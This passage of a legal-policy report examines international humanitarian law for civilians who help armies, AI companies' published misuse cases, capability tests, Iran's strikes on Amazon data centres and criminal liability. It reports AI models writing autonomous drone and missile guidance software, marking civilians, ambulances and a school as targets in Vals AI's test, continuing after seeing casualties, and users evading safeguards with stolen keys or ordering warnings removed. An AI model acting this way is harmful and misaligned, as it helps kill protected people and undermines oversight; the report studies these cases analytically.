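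If the charge against Behzad was true, he did roughly what an e-Enemy user does: he sent positions to be checked and stored, but not for any particular attack. Under the ICRC's approach, he would normally have kept his protection from attack. IHL did not protect him from trial, because a state may punish its own citizens for helping the enemy, but human rights law limits the sentence. Iran has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which reserves the death penalty for "the most serious crimes", and the UN committee that oversees the treaty interprets this as intentional killing.

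Iranian officials say the Mossad has been trying to recruit people inside the country through direct and indirect channels since the war began. If the Telegram administrator was real and worked for Israel, the offer to Behzad was a very low-effort appeal for informants, which asked him to risk being hanged on the strength of a stranger's promise of a secure channel. The tools in these cases were phones, a map app and Telegram. The investigators did not describe any use of AI, though an AI model that can work out where a photograph was taken would have made Safvat's pictures more useful to whoever saw them.

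### What a state owes the people it recruits

IHL does not expressly prohibit states from asking adult civilians for help, and most lawyers conclude that states may do so. DeGroote also reports a minority view that a state violates the principle of distinction between soldiers and civilians if it encourages civilians to take a direct part in hostilities. Others in the minority rely on the state's duty to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations, for instance by moving them away from military targets. Mačák observes that this duty covers people until they start to participate, so a state can hardly fulfil it by urging them to start.

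Conscription is a problem for the minority view. A state may conscript the same people and so expose them to attack at any time, and it would be odd if it could not also ask them to report a missile. Unlike volunteers with an app, however, conscripts have uniforms and combatant immunity. Uniforms protect nearby civilians by helping the enemy tell them apart from soldiers, and immunity protects conscripts from prosecution by the enemy for lawful acts of war.

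This is the best argument for the order of preference that Greipl and colleagues recommend. Where feasible, states should avoid drawing civilians into activities close to the hostilities. If they intend to use civilians anyway, they should enrol them in the armed forces, or at least inform them of the risks and their obligations. However, enrolment extends the time during which a volunteer can lawfully be attacked. A civilian who hacks a military network for two hours a week is a lawful target only during those two hours, but if she became a soldier she would be one all week. Some volunteers might sensibly refuse to enrol, especially those whom the enemy could bomb but is unlikely to capture.

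No treaty mentions a duty to warn. Greipl and colleagues infer it from the duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations. Winther and Nilsson reason similarly, and argue that the duty applies to e-Enemy because reporting through it is part of the Ukrainian army's targeting process. They read "constant care" as a requirement to weigh military needs against the danger to civilians, so a state that runs such an app should keep reassessing the danger and explain who may report, how, and when not to. That seems a modest demand, and the defence ministry's advice about phones met part of it.

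A state owes less to the other side's civilians than to its own. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions against the effects of attacks, protects civilians under a party's own control. An Iranian who sends coordinates to Israel is under Iran's control, so he can rely only on Israel's vaguer duty of constant care, although he runs a much greater risk than most people who report to their own government.

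Children are the one group that a state must actively keep out of the fighting. Article 77 of Additional Protocol I sets this duty for children under 15, and Winther and Nilsson point out that a state can violate it by failing to act as well as by recruiting. An age limit would be an obvious measure, and ePPO already has one. The IT Army appears to have no such limit, since children have joined its attacks. Most of those attacks probably fell short of direct participation, but nobody can expect a child to know the difference.

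A state's duties towards hackers also protect the people those hackers attack. Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for a private group that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. Lawyers have long disagreed about how much control this takes. The International Court of Justice requires effective control over the particular act, while the ICRC thinks overall control is enough for an organised armed group. Both agree that money and equipment alone are not enough. If a Ukrainian official told the IT Army's administrators to take down a particular Russian bank, Ukraine would be responsible for an operation against a civilian object. Ukraine would probably not be responsible if the administrators chose the bank themselves, as the government implies when it describes the IT Army as a separate volunteer community.

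Independence does not end the state's duties, because it must still not encourage violations and must do what it feasibly can to prevent and punish them among the people under its authority. Greipl and colleagues suggest some inexpensive ways to do this:

- spread the rules through social media, apps and radio;
- write model codes of conduct and ask hacker groups to adopt them;
- make cyber operations that violate IHL a crime in national law;
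- tell hackers what penalties they face, as some states already tell citizens who go abroad to fight.

States have partly acknowledged the problem. In October 2024 the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together governments, the ICRC and the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, adopted Resolution 2 by consensus. The conference noted that parties can use digital technology to encourage civilians to support operations in armed conflict, and expressed concern that these civilians "may not be aware of the risks involved" or of the legal limits on their conduct. De Kerviler's *Protection of civilians against digital threats* reproduces the main passages.

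That wording is in the preamble. In the passages that de Kerviler reproduces, the numbered paragraphs contain no instruction to governments to stop encouraging civilians or to warn them, and the resolution would not bind states in any case. A year earlier, an advisory board that the ICRC had set up on digital threats was much more direct. It advised warring parties never to urge civilians into direct participation by digital means, and to put clear warnings in their digital tools, with practical advice on how users can protect themselves. The difference between the two texts gives a fair idea of what governments were willing to sign. Diplomats have since discussed some of these questions in a working group on digital technology, part of a global initiative to strengthen political commitment to IHL. The group planned to continue its discussions into 2026.

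### The case for involving everyone

Some governments want more civilian involvement. The Nordic and Baltic states plan for "total" or "comprehensive" defence, in which the whole of society helps to resist an invasion. Sweden's total defence duty applies to residents aged 16 to 70. Estonia's Defence League, a military-style volunteer organisation under the defence ministry, has had a cyber unit for more than a decade.

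Estonia has about 1.4 million people and cannot match Russia, its neighbour, soldier for soldier, so it tries to deter an attack by making itself hard to occupy, with civilians' help. Its planners can also point to Ukraine, where civilians with phones have helped gunners find cruise missiles. A state that refused such help would protect its citizens from Russian retaliation but leave them more exposed to Russian missiles. People will also film enemy tanks even if nobody asks them to. With an official channel, the state can at least check who they are, exclude children and pass evidence of crimes to prosecutors.

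Most tasks that total defence gives civilians do not endanger their protection. Running a hospital, repairing power lines or distributing food is not direct participation in hostilities, even if the state organises it as part of a defence plan. The problem arises only for the few who would report targets or attack networks, and the Nordic and Baltic states have time to prepare for it that Ukraine lacked in February 2022. They can decide in peacetime who will do this work, enrol those people in a force with a commander and insignia, and explain the risks to everyone else. Estonia's cyber unit is much closer to what Greipl and colleagues recommend than a Telegram channel that anybody can join is.

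The plans are weakest where occupation is likely. In occupied territory, the safety of a spotter and her neighbours depends on the enemy's restraint. A government that tells everybody to resist makes it easier for the occupier's soldiers to suspect everybody, and in Ukraine some soldiers were already quick to shoot people for holding phones. Estonia may still be right to prepare, but a general appeal to report the enemy seems a worse idea in a border town than in the capital.

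### Lawful targets, or criminals and spies?

States have prosecuted civilian helpers far more openly than they have claimed a right to attack them. Iran announced thousands of arrests and publicized its executions. Ukraine and Russia both have criminal laws against revealing their troops' positions. The Fourth Geneva Convention also provides for the trial of spies in occupied territory.

Nevertheless, these prosecutions are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Iran could arrest Behzad because he lived in Iran. A government that can arrest a helper has no reason to decide whether it could lawfully attack him, so its trials are little evidence of how it would treat a spotter across the front line. The same person can also be subject to both, since a civilian who gives a battery its target is open to attack while she does it and to prosecution afterwards.

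Written statements are the clearest evidence that states regard some civilian helpers as lawful targets. Germany and the United States both say that sending tactical information for use in an attack can count as direct participation in hostilities, and neither limits this to people who are in uniform or at the scene. But these statements concern information for a particular fight, so they do not justify shooting someone merely for owning a phone.

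The shootings in Ukraine do not support a wider rule either. A state does not weaken a rule by breaking it if it denies the facts or pleads an exception. The International Court of Justice reasoned along these lines in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. Russia has denied that its soldiers killed any civilians in Bucha. If it had believed that people with phones were lawful targets, it would have had every reason to say so. The defector's account, if true, therefore shows how some soldiers behaved and perhaps what their officers ordered, but not a legal position that Russia was prepared to defend.

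State practice therefore fits the narrower reading of the law. Governments claim the right to attack people who contribute to a specific attack, and they treat nearly everyone else who helps the enemy as a criminal or a spy. For many volunteers, prosecution is a greater danger than attack because the risk lasts longer. A spotter who sends a single report regains her protection from attack within minutes, at least in the ICRC's view. Iran hanged Safvat in August 2026 partly for a video he had allegedly made 14 months earlier.

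## What people at war have done with commercial models

Like governments, companies that host AI models can learn what civilian helpers do, because they can see what their users ask for. Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, publish some of what they find.

The fullest account so far is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Many concern fraud, data theft or spying on dissidents, but several involve people in or close to a war. Anthropic picked the most notable cases rather than typical ones, and outsiders can check only the parts that left traces elsewhere. The report is good evidence of what some people have tried to do with a commercial model, but not of how many others have.

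### Weapons software

In mid-May 2026 a small group in Russia began using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write software for a swarm of small attack drones. The group wanted the drones to coordinate, pick targets (including people), and detonate without a human decision. Claude supplied the core of the software, and the group got as far as simulations and tests on real circuit boards. Anthropic does not mention any refusals by Claude. The company found the group through its own investigations and banned the accounts.

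The group used footage of fighting in Ukraine to train the software to recognise targets as "enemy" or "friendly". Neither label fits a civilian, such as a farmer on the road.

If the programmers were civilians, they probably kept their protection from attack, as engineers in a drone factory do. They used a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as a demonstration target, but that would affect that protection only if somebody had planned a real attack on it.

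A cell in northern Yemen came closer to a working weapon. Its members were developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and another family of missiles. They used several copies of Claude Code in place of software engineers. One wrote guidance software, another did research, and a third checked the first one's code. Anthropic, which again found the activity itself, reports that its safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude to help them work out why.

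Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a weapon. It banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation tools that run without Claude, so the work may have continued.

The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen, though Anthropic does not name the group behind the cell. Even if the members belonged to an armed group, the ICRC would not treat them as the group's fighters merely for developing weapons outside specific operations. The wording of their question to Claude about the failed test reveals little about its legal meaning, because they could have asked the same thing while fixing the rocket for an attack planned for the next morning. In that case, they would have been preparing a specific hostile act and could have lost their protection.

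### Targeting the US Navy

A user linked to Iran had Claude help prepare material, all from public sources, for attacks on American naval forces in the region. The user compiled the identification codes that ships and aircraft broadcast, an inventory of websites that reveal naval movements, and a list of US personnel taken from the captions of military photographs. Claude also helped build the program that turned this material into targeting handbooks, and helped catalogue known security flaws in shipboard equipment. Anthropic does not mention any refusals in this case or explain how it noticed the account. It banned the user and informed government authorities.

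Under the ICRC's approach, compiling a handbook is not direct participation in hostilities, though sending a missile crew a destroyer's current position would be. But these ships are American, and under the broader American test an officer could regard the user as a lawful target just for compiling the handbook.

All of this assumes that the user was a civilian. The same account did software work for Iranian state systems, including parts of a mass-surveillance platform, so the user seems more likely to have been an official or a contractor than an enthusiast. If he was an officer in the Revolutionary Guard, the Americans could lawfully have attacked him at any time during the war, regardless of what he was using the model for.

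### What the models can do

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published the same month, tested how much of this work the models can do alone. It compared several Claude models with open-weight models from Chinese developers, including Kimi K3.

In one test, the models wrote software to fly a simulated drone into a car and could revise it after each of 12 launches. In another, they guessed the locations of 6,000 Flickr photographs, including holiday photos, without searching the web.

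| Model | Drone hits a parked, brightly coloured car | Drone hits a car at road speed | Median error in placing a photograph | Photographs placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 385 km | 16.7% |

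The drone results were much worse in harder conditions. No model could reliably hit a car that was camouflaged, took evasive action or drove among decoys, and even Opus 5 hit its target on only 20 per cent of launches across all nine settings. Anthropic regards the results as a floor, because a real developer could search the web, test real hardware and correct the model's mistakes. That is reasonable, but the simulation was also simpler than the real world, and a volunteer with good software still needs a drone, explosives and somewhere to practise.

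The photograph results look much better than people's. The best players of GeoGuessr, an online game about recognising places, have a median error of 151 kilometres, though on a different set of pictures. But an answer that is 37 kilometres off, or even one kilometre off, is too imprecise for a gunner to use. The volunteer in the restaurant would gain less from this ability than the figures suggest, since she already knows which town she is in. The ability most threatens people whose pictures reach strangers, such as a soldier who posts a view from his new base. Anthropic notes that its tests do not measure whether a model can find an exact position on a thinly populated battlefield in time to act on it.

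Written posts can also reveal where people live and which accounts are theirs. Anthropic gave the models a week of old Twitter posts from each of 1,697 people and asked where each person lived. The best model had a median error of 20 kilometres. At least one model placed 135 of the people within a kilometre of their home, mostly because they had named a hall of residence, a bar or a street. In another test, with invented social media accounts, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and what kind of person it was. An analyst would need two and a half hours just to read the material, which was about 37,000 words long.

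For identifying or locating an enemy, speed probably matters more than precision. A volunteer can now check hundreds of soldiers' accounts in an evening, and one careless post is enough to identify or locate a soldier. Kimi K3 was well behind the best Claude models at writing drone software but close to them at finding people's homes, and anyone with enough computing power can run it without a provider noticing. Anthropic has an interest in stressing this danger because it competes with Chinese developers and argues for keeping advanced chips from China, but its figures do not exaggerate Kimi K3's abilities.

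### Hackers and propagandists

In spring 2026 a single French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took data including about 140,000 records that contained people's political opinions. The hacker then built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

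This was ordinary crime outside any armed conflict, so IHL did not apply. The case still matters for wartime volunteers because, according to Anthropic, it was one of the operations in which teams of agents ran for hours or days with little supervision, though people still chose the targets. Saito and colleagues knew of no volunteer in the war in Ukraine who had worked this way by June 2026. But one politically motivated person had already done so in peacetime, against political parties and newspapers, and could have used the same agents against an army's supplier.

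The hacker did all this for a month using stolen access keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the provider, so the requests looked to Anthropic as if they came from the keys' legitimate owners.

Nine of Anthropic's cases are influence operations, and the ones linked to wars were mostly the work of institutions:

- A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a contractor for Sputnik's Spanish service and an employee of a Russian state broadcaster used Claude to write, translate and adapt material for Russian state media. In one operation Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings.
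- People working in or for three Iranian state propaganda bodies used it to write campaign plans and manuals. During the 2026 war one of them attributed false claims to the American research institutes CSIS, Brookings and RAND.
- At least four employees of media outlets belonging to the Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, were behind an operation in which Claude imitated a real activist. It learned his style from some 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then chatted with his contacts, some of them inside Iran.
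- A user whom Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates had Claude write testimony about the war in Sudan, for supposedly independent witnesses to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council.

None of this is direct participation in hostilities. The Mojahedin's operation may have been the most dangerous to others, because Iran treats the group as a terrorist organisation and the activist's contacts did not know they were talking to it.

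Claude's most important refusal came in the Central African Republic, where Russian forces have helped the government fight armed groups. A Russian-speaking user in the capital, Bangui, who produced stories for a pro-Russian radio station, asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. In such a country, a false label can get a civilian killed. The case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian mercenaries. Anthropic found most of the other cases through its own detection systems and investigations.

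OpenAI's most recent comparable publication, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), describes two influence operations that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) summarises both. In the first, Russians set up a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. The centre's local researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

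In the second, people in Iran invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the conflict with the United States in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles, draft pitches to editors and write batches of comments that hardly anybody read. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) adds that the network became more active after the war began.

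OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), mainly covers scams and covert influence operations. Neither OpenAI report lists a case like the Yemeni missile cell. This may reflect differences in what the companies look for and choose to publish as much as differences between their users.

### Asking the models to mark targets

Misuse reports cover only people whom a provider noticed. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published in November, took a more direct approach. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, asked leading models from several developers to do part of the work of an autonomous weapon and recorded how they responded. It used three settings:

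- **Drone images.** Vals AI built a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances, and asked the models to mark targets in pictures from almost 200 camera positions.
- **A battlefield survey.** The models reported whether people were visible at a series of locations. A strike followed each positive report, and the models then saw a picture of the result. In one version they also chose where the drone would go next.
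- **Satellite images.** The models marked and ranked targets in real pictures of the part of Minab, in Iran, where the elementary school that American strikes hit stands next to a military complex.

The models usually complied. In the drone images, they often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or could no longer fight. Many marked the school in Minab. In the survey, most continued after seeing casualties, though some stopped. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, wrote in its reasoning that a picture seemed to show casualties and added "that's fine, just report". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations, although it was shown pictures of the aftermath after 20 of its reports.

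The models seldom refused, and they did not always keep refusing. Developers can also run a separate filter that screens requests and answers and can block them whatever the model does. No such filter blocked any of Vals AI's requests. Anthropic had announced new filters in September, but it described them as covering explosives and weapons development, which do not include marking people in a picture.

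Vals AI did not measure how accurately the models find targets, whether their choices would comply with IHL, or how they would perform in a real weapon or in American military work. It also did not ask them to decide on a strike, which they typically refuse to do. Most of the drone scenes were artificial. The survey results need particularly careful interpretation, because a model that truthfully reports a visible person is answering the question, not mistaking a civilian for a soldier. The results from the drone and satellite settings are more troubling, since marking an ambulance as a target is wrong on any reading of the task.

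The test suggests that if a volunteer ran drone pictures through such a model for a crew preparing to fire, some of her marks would be on people protected from attack. The crew would still have to verify the marks, but she could send them much faster than the crew could check them.

### What the provider cannot see

Applying IHL to these users starts with asking whether each was a soldier, a contractor or a volunteer, and the provider usually cannot tell. It sees an account, what the user typed, and the connection's apparent location. Even the location is unreliable. Anthropic does not serve Russia or Iran, and OpenAI does not serve Russia, so many of the users closest to these wars hide where they are.

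| User | What the provider concluded | What it had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Russian drone swarm group | Probably freelancers, not a state body | Eight of its nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work |
| Yemeni missile cell | A cell in northern Yemen, no group named | Not stated |
| User targeting the US Navy | Linked to Iran | The account also did work for Iranian state systems |
| Iranian propagandists | People working in or for three named institutions | They named their employers in conversation, and their documents carried official footers |
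| Inventors of the fake journalists | Unidentified people, apparently in Iran | Persian requests and disguised connections |

The provider could identify only the Iranian propagandists, mainly because they were careless. The Russian drone group claimed that the defence ministry funded it, but Anthropic could not verify this. Its members were contractors if the claim was true, and may have been volunteers hoping to attract a sponsor if it was not. They were probably civilians in either case, but a provider could not have ruled out that one of them was a serving soldier working in the evenings.

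In another case, someone used Claude to recruit informants close to Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army. Claude translated the conversations into and from Syrian Arabic but declined several requests, including help with covert interrogation. Even with the user's messages, working language and list of targets, Anthropic believes only with low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

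A user's name and employer would not always show whether they directly participated in hostilities, because that depends on whether their work was part of a specific attack, which happens outside the account. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see what happens to an influence operation's content after it leaves the platform, and the same is true of a set of coordinates. Anthropic also found a Russian purchasing manager's attempts to evade export controls hard to detect, because each request for a quotation looked like ordinary office work.

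None of the wartime cases that the two companies describe involves a volunteer helping Ukraine. Such volunteers may seldom use these models in ways that break the companies' rules, or the companies may not have noticed them or may have preferred not to write about them. A Ukrainian who asks a model to identify a truck in a photograph gives the provider very little to notice, because the same question could come from a gunner, a war crimes investigator, a journalist or somebody deciding whether it is safe to walk home.

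## When an AI company, its staff or its data centres can be attacked or prosecuted

A company that hosts an AI model may not know that someone is using it to help aim a mortar. Even so, the opposing side might claim a right to attack the company's engineers or bomb the buildings where its models run, and a prosecutor might charge its managers with helping to commit a war crime. Different rules govern each of these risks, so a building can be a lawful target even when everyone who works in it is a protected civilian.

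### Engineers and support staff

Employees of an AI company are civilians unless they belong to a state's armed forces, formally or in practice. The company itself cannot be a party to a war between states. Greipl and colleagues accept that it could in principle become a party to a war involving armed groups, but only if it met the same conditions of organisation and violence as any other group.

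Staff who build and sell technology keep their protection from attack. Greipl and colleagues reach this conclusion for people who make and sell hacking tools, as they do for people who make and sell munitions. They extend it to employees who look for zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about), even if the employees share them with a warring party. If selling an army a way into its enemy's computers is not direct participation in hostilities, then training a general-purpose chatbot certainly isn't.

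Defending an army's computers is legally riskier than supplying the army with tools. Greipl and colleagues warn that employees who protect a military network against cyber operations could be taking a direct part in hostilities. Sharing intelligence about hackers' methods to protect a hospital does not count as direct participation, but sharing it to protect a military objective might. A contractor who guards a power company's network often cannot tell whether an attacker is a criminal or an enemy intelligence service, so it is doubtful that the contractor's work has a belligerent nexus.

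AI may draw more engineers towards the fighting. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, predicts that suppliers will need to constantly monitor, update and refine many military AI products during use. Armies that do not fully understand what they have bought will also rely on the suppliers' advice. Under the ICRC's test, an engineer who releases a monthly update to target-recognition software is in the same position as a factory worker. If she adjusts the software during a raid because it keeps missing camouflaged tanks, she resembles the specialists who collect data for a drone strike, and the enemy could lawfully attack her while she is making the changes.

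An engineer can do such work from another country, but some engineers will work much closer to the fighting. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, foresees suppliers sending civilian technicians to the battlefield. It also asks whether the staff of a data centre that serves an army could lose their protection from attack. Staff who replace failed disks and keep the building cool probably do not, for the same reason that munitions workers do not. But they may die in a lawful strike on the building, as civilians who work beside an ammunition depot may die in a strike on the depot.

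The company's role is very different when a volunteer asks a public chatbot which street some trucks are parked in and forwards the answer to an artillery battery. The answer helps the battery aim, but nobody at the company did anything for that attack. The people who trained the model finished months earlier, and the people on duty are keeping a service running for millions of users. They contribute to the strike as a telephone company's technicians do when a spotter rings the gunners. Their work is not part of the operation, and it is not designed to help one side against the other.

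The position could change if an employee became personally involved. If a filter flags the volunteer's request during the attack, a reviewer who lets it through because it breaks no company rule has not acted in support of either side. A reviewer who supports the volunteer's cause and corrects the coordinates has joined the attack. One who switches off the filter for that account so that a strike she knows about can go ahead is harder to classify, but she would probably be a participant too under the ICRC's reasoning about specific operations.

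Companies can also hurt an army by withdrawing a service. In 2025 Microsoft cut off the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 from its cloud services, which the unit had reportedly used to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Such a decision may disrupt military work more than most hackers do. But the ICRC does not count refusing to act as a lookout as military harm, and the same reasoning should protect managers who close an army's account. It would not protect an employee who left the account open and secretly gave the army wrong answers during a battle.

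### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Amazon Web Services rents out computing power and storage from its data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed 136 drones hit two of these data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The strikes caused fires and power failures, and water from the firefighting did further damage. A third data centre, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone hit nearby, and it is unclear whether Iran had aimed at the data centre. UNIDIR describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

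The digital rights group SMEX reports that the outages disrupted the taxi and delivery platform Careem and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay. People also lost access to banking apps. Amazon advised customers to move their work out of its Middle East regions and said that full recovery would probably take months. Iranian attacks damaged its facilities in Bahrain again in March and April. American and Israeli forces meanwhile bombed at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard.

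Iranian state television said the Guard had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Ten days later the Tasnim news agency listed about 30 more sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle and called them "enemy technology infrastructure". According to a Euronews account that SMEX quotes, Iran chose most of them because they develop AI or coordinate cloud services in the region.

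Neither explanation meets the legal standard. Just Security points out that an army has to find out what a building is for before attacking it, and cannot attack to find out. Developing AI does not make an office a lawful target, because the legal test is what each building does for the enemy's military.

### When a data centre becomes a target

In law, a building is either a military objective or a civilian object. It is a military objective only if, in the circumstances at the time, it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers the attacker a definite military advantage.

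A data centre contributes effectively to military action if it stores military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI, but not if it only holds the personnel records of government park rangers. According to Just Security, a contract between the company and an army is not enough, because the building itself must serve the army or be about to. Past use does not count either, so a data centre where engineers trained a model before the war no longer contributes if the army now runs that model elsewhere.

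Lawyers disagree about how directly an object must contribute to military action to be a lawful target. The American *Law of War Manual* says that the contribution need not be direct, while a study group of the International Law Association requires a close link between the object and the fighting. The threshold is fairly low on either view. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that shared commercial clouds are becoming more plausible targets as they support more military AI.

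The requirement of a definite advantage is the more promising protection for a shared data centre, but experts disagree about how backups affect it. Greipl and colleagues point out that digital systems can reroute traffic immediately. If the army's work simply continues in another building, an attacker may be unable to show that destroying this one offers a definite advantage, in which case the data centre remains a civilian object. UNIDIR says the attacker should assess the advantage as if no backups existed. Just Security says backups affect only the size of the advantage. In its view, destroying one of several copies still helps the attacker a little, and that small gain has to outweigh the harm to civilians.

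Nobody may attack a civilian data centre, even at night when it is empty. If the data centre is a military objective, its civilian customers have to rely on the rules about proportionality and precautions for protection.

The ICRC's argument is strongest for stored files, since an army with copies elsewhere loses almost nothing. It is weaker for AI that must answer within moments during a battle, because such systems work best on computers near the fighting and need specialised chips that other data centres may not have spare. The argument also weakens with each additional building the attacker hits. Amazon divides each region into separate clusters so that one accident cannot stop them all, but Iran struck two sites in the Emirates on the same day. It seems odd that a data centre could be civilian if an enemy attacks it alone but military if the enemy also attacks its neighbours, although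 a definition that depends on the circumstances at the time allows for this.

If an army's use of a shared data centre makes it a military objective, an attacker may lawfully target the whole building. The United States and Israel hold that when attackers cannot hit one part of such an object without damaging the rest, they need not count damage to its civilian parts as civilian harm. The ICRC holds that they must count damage to every server they can identify as purely civilian, and must consider whether a cyber operation could cut off the army's access without a bomb.

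This calculation weighs deaths, injuries and damage to objects, so the loss of a civilian service, such as a week without banking apps, matters only if it leads to something like severe hunger. Whether deleted data counts as a damaged object is disputed. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026), a research paper from the London institute Chatham House, lists Denmark, Chile and Israel among the states that say it does not. Austria, Finland, Germany, Norway and Romania take a broader view.

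### Whether Iran's strikes were lawful

Nobody has published evidence that any army used the data centres that Iran hit. American rules require the military's cloud data to be kept in the United States or on the military's own bases, unless an official authorises an exception. American forces do rely on Amazon elsewhere. Just Security cites reports that they kept using Anthropic's Claude during the war, and presumes that this depended on Amazon data centres. It does not suggest that these were the ones in the Gulf. If the Gulf sites had no military use and were not about to get one, the strikes violated the ban on attacking civilian objects. Just Security draws no firmer conclusion because too few facts are public.

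Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, are less cautious. They conclude that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes, and that even proof of military use might not have made them lawful. They consider such an attack likely to be indiscriminate because a drone cannot distinguish an army's servers from a hospital's in the same hall. They draw on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which prohibits a cyber attack on a mostly civilian data centre if the attacker could have used a more focused cyber weapon.

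That argument does not fully support their conclusion. The manual's rule concerns an attacker who had a better weapon available, and Iran may not have had one. A drone aimed at a building that is itself a military objective has a specific target, so the better objection is that the harm to civilians was excessive. Calling the strikes war crimes also requires evidence of the commanders' intent and knowledge, which the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires. A commander who sincerely believed the sites were military objectives could have violated IHL without committing a war crime. The Guard's stated reason makes that defence harder to sustain, because it implies that the commanders did not yet know what the buildings were used for.

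SMEX wants data centres to be off limits altogether. That is a reasonable aim for a new treaty, but it is hard to derive from the present definition of a military objective, which almost any civilian object can meet through its use.

### Could volunteers make a data centre a target?

When a volunteer sends a question to a hosted model, a computer in a data centre processes it. If she uses the answer to direct artillery fire, the data centre has contributed to military action, though perhaps for only two seconds. This is very unlikely to make it a target. The contribution must be discernible, and an enemy would have to know which of the provider's many buildings had handled the request. By the time the enemy found out, the request would be over, and there would be no reason to expect the same building to handle the next one. Destroying the building would also bring no definite advantage, because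 the volunteer could put the same question to another company's model.

Heavy use alone would not change this. Ten thousand volunteers spread over several providers would still be using computers that nobody can isolate, shared with millions of people who want recipes or help with homework. The answer could be different if an army built a reporting app that sent every photograph through one hosted model and passed the results straight to its guns. If all that traffic ran through a single data centre near the front, the site would have a steady military use and the enemy could gain a lot by destroying it. But the army would then be the user, even though volunteers took the pictures.

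The provider's computers may also be in a country at peace, and an enemy that bombed them might start a war with that country. Just Security treats Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain as starting an armed conflict with each.

### Criminal courts

In principle, IHL places no duties directly on a technology company. It binds the company's staff when their acts are connected with an armed conflict, so an engineer who helps to aim an attack at a village can commit a war crime. National law may also punish the company. Greipl and colleagues want states whose laws allow companies to be prosecuted to make sure that those laws cover technology firms.

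The International Criminal Court can try only people, so it could try an AI company's chief executive but not the company or its AI model. On 3 December 2025 the court's prosecutor issued a policy on crimes that people commit or facilitate by digital means. The American Society of International Law describes it as the first major response of its kind by an international prosecuting authority. GMA News reports that the prosecutor is ready to pursue "both the perpetrators and the facilitators".

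A person can be guilty of assisting a crime only if somebody commits or attempts it, which rules out this kind of liability in most of the cases that might worry an AI company. A volunteer who uses a chatbot to report a tank may lose her protection from attack, but hitting a tank is not a war crime. The company's managers have therefore assisted no international crime, even if they knew what the volunteer was doing.

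Mistakes by the model will often produce the same result. Wilmshurst and colleagues discuss an operator who approves a target that an AI system has wrongly identified as military. The operator probably commits no war crime, because they neither intended nor foresaw an attack on a civilian object, in which case nobody can be an accomplice to one. They make an exception for people who know that their system mistakes civilians for lawful targets. Leading models often marked ambulances as targets in Vals AI's tests, so a person who now let such a model choose targets without checking them would find it harder to claim ignorance.

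Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, if the help had some effect on the crime. Wilmshurst and colleagues think the heads of digital service providers will usually lack this purpose, because they are running a business and do not want the crime to happen. They would make an exception for someone who runs a home-grown platform that an authoritarian leader has promoted to help carry out the regime's crimes.

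Article 25(3)(d) is easier to satisfy. It covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and it is enough that they know what the group intends. The contribution must be significant, but the court sets no fixed minimum. Rethinking SLIC's *An arms trade case at the International Criminal Court* argues that, because of this provision, lawyers may overstate the importance of the purpose requirement. Aksenova's *Corporate Complicity in International Criminal Law* (2021) examines how both provisions could apply to officials of European companies whose weapons the Saudi-led coalition used in Yemen.

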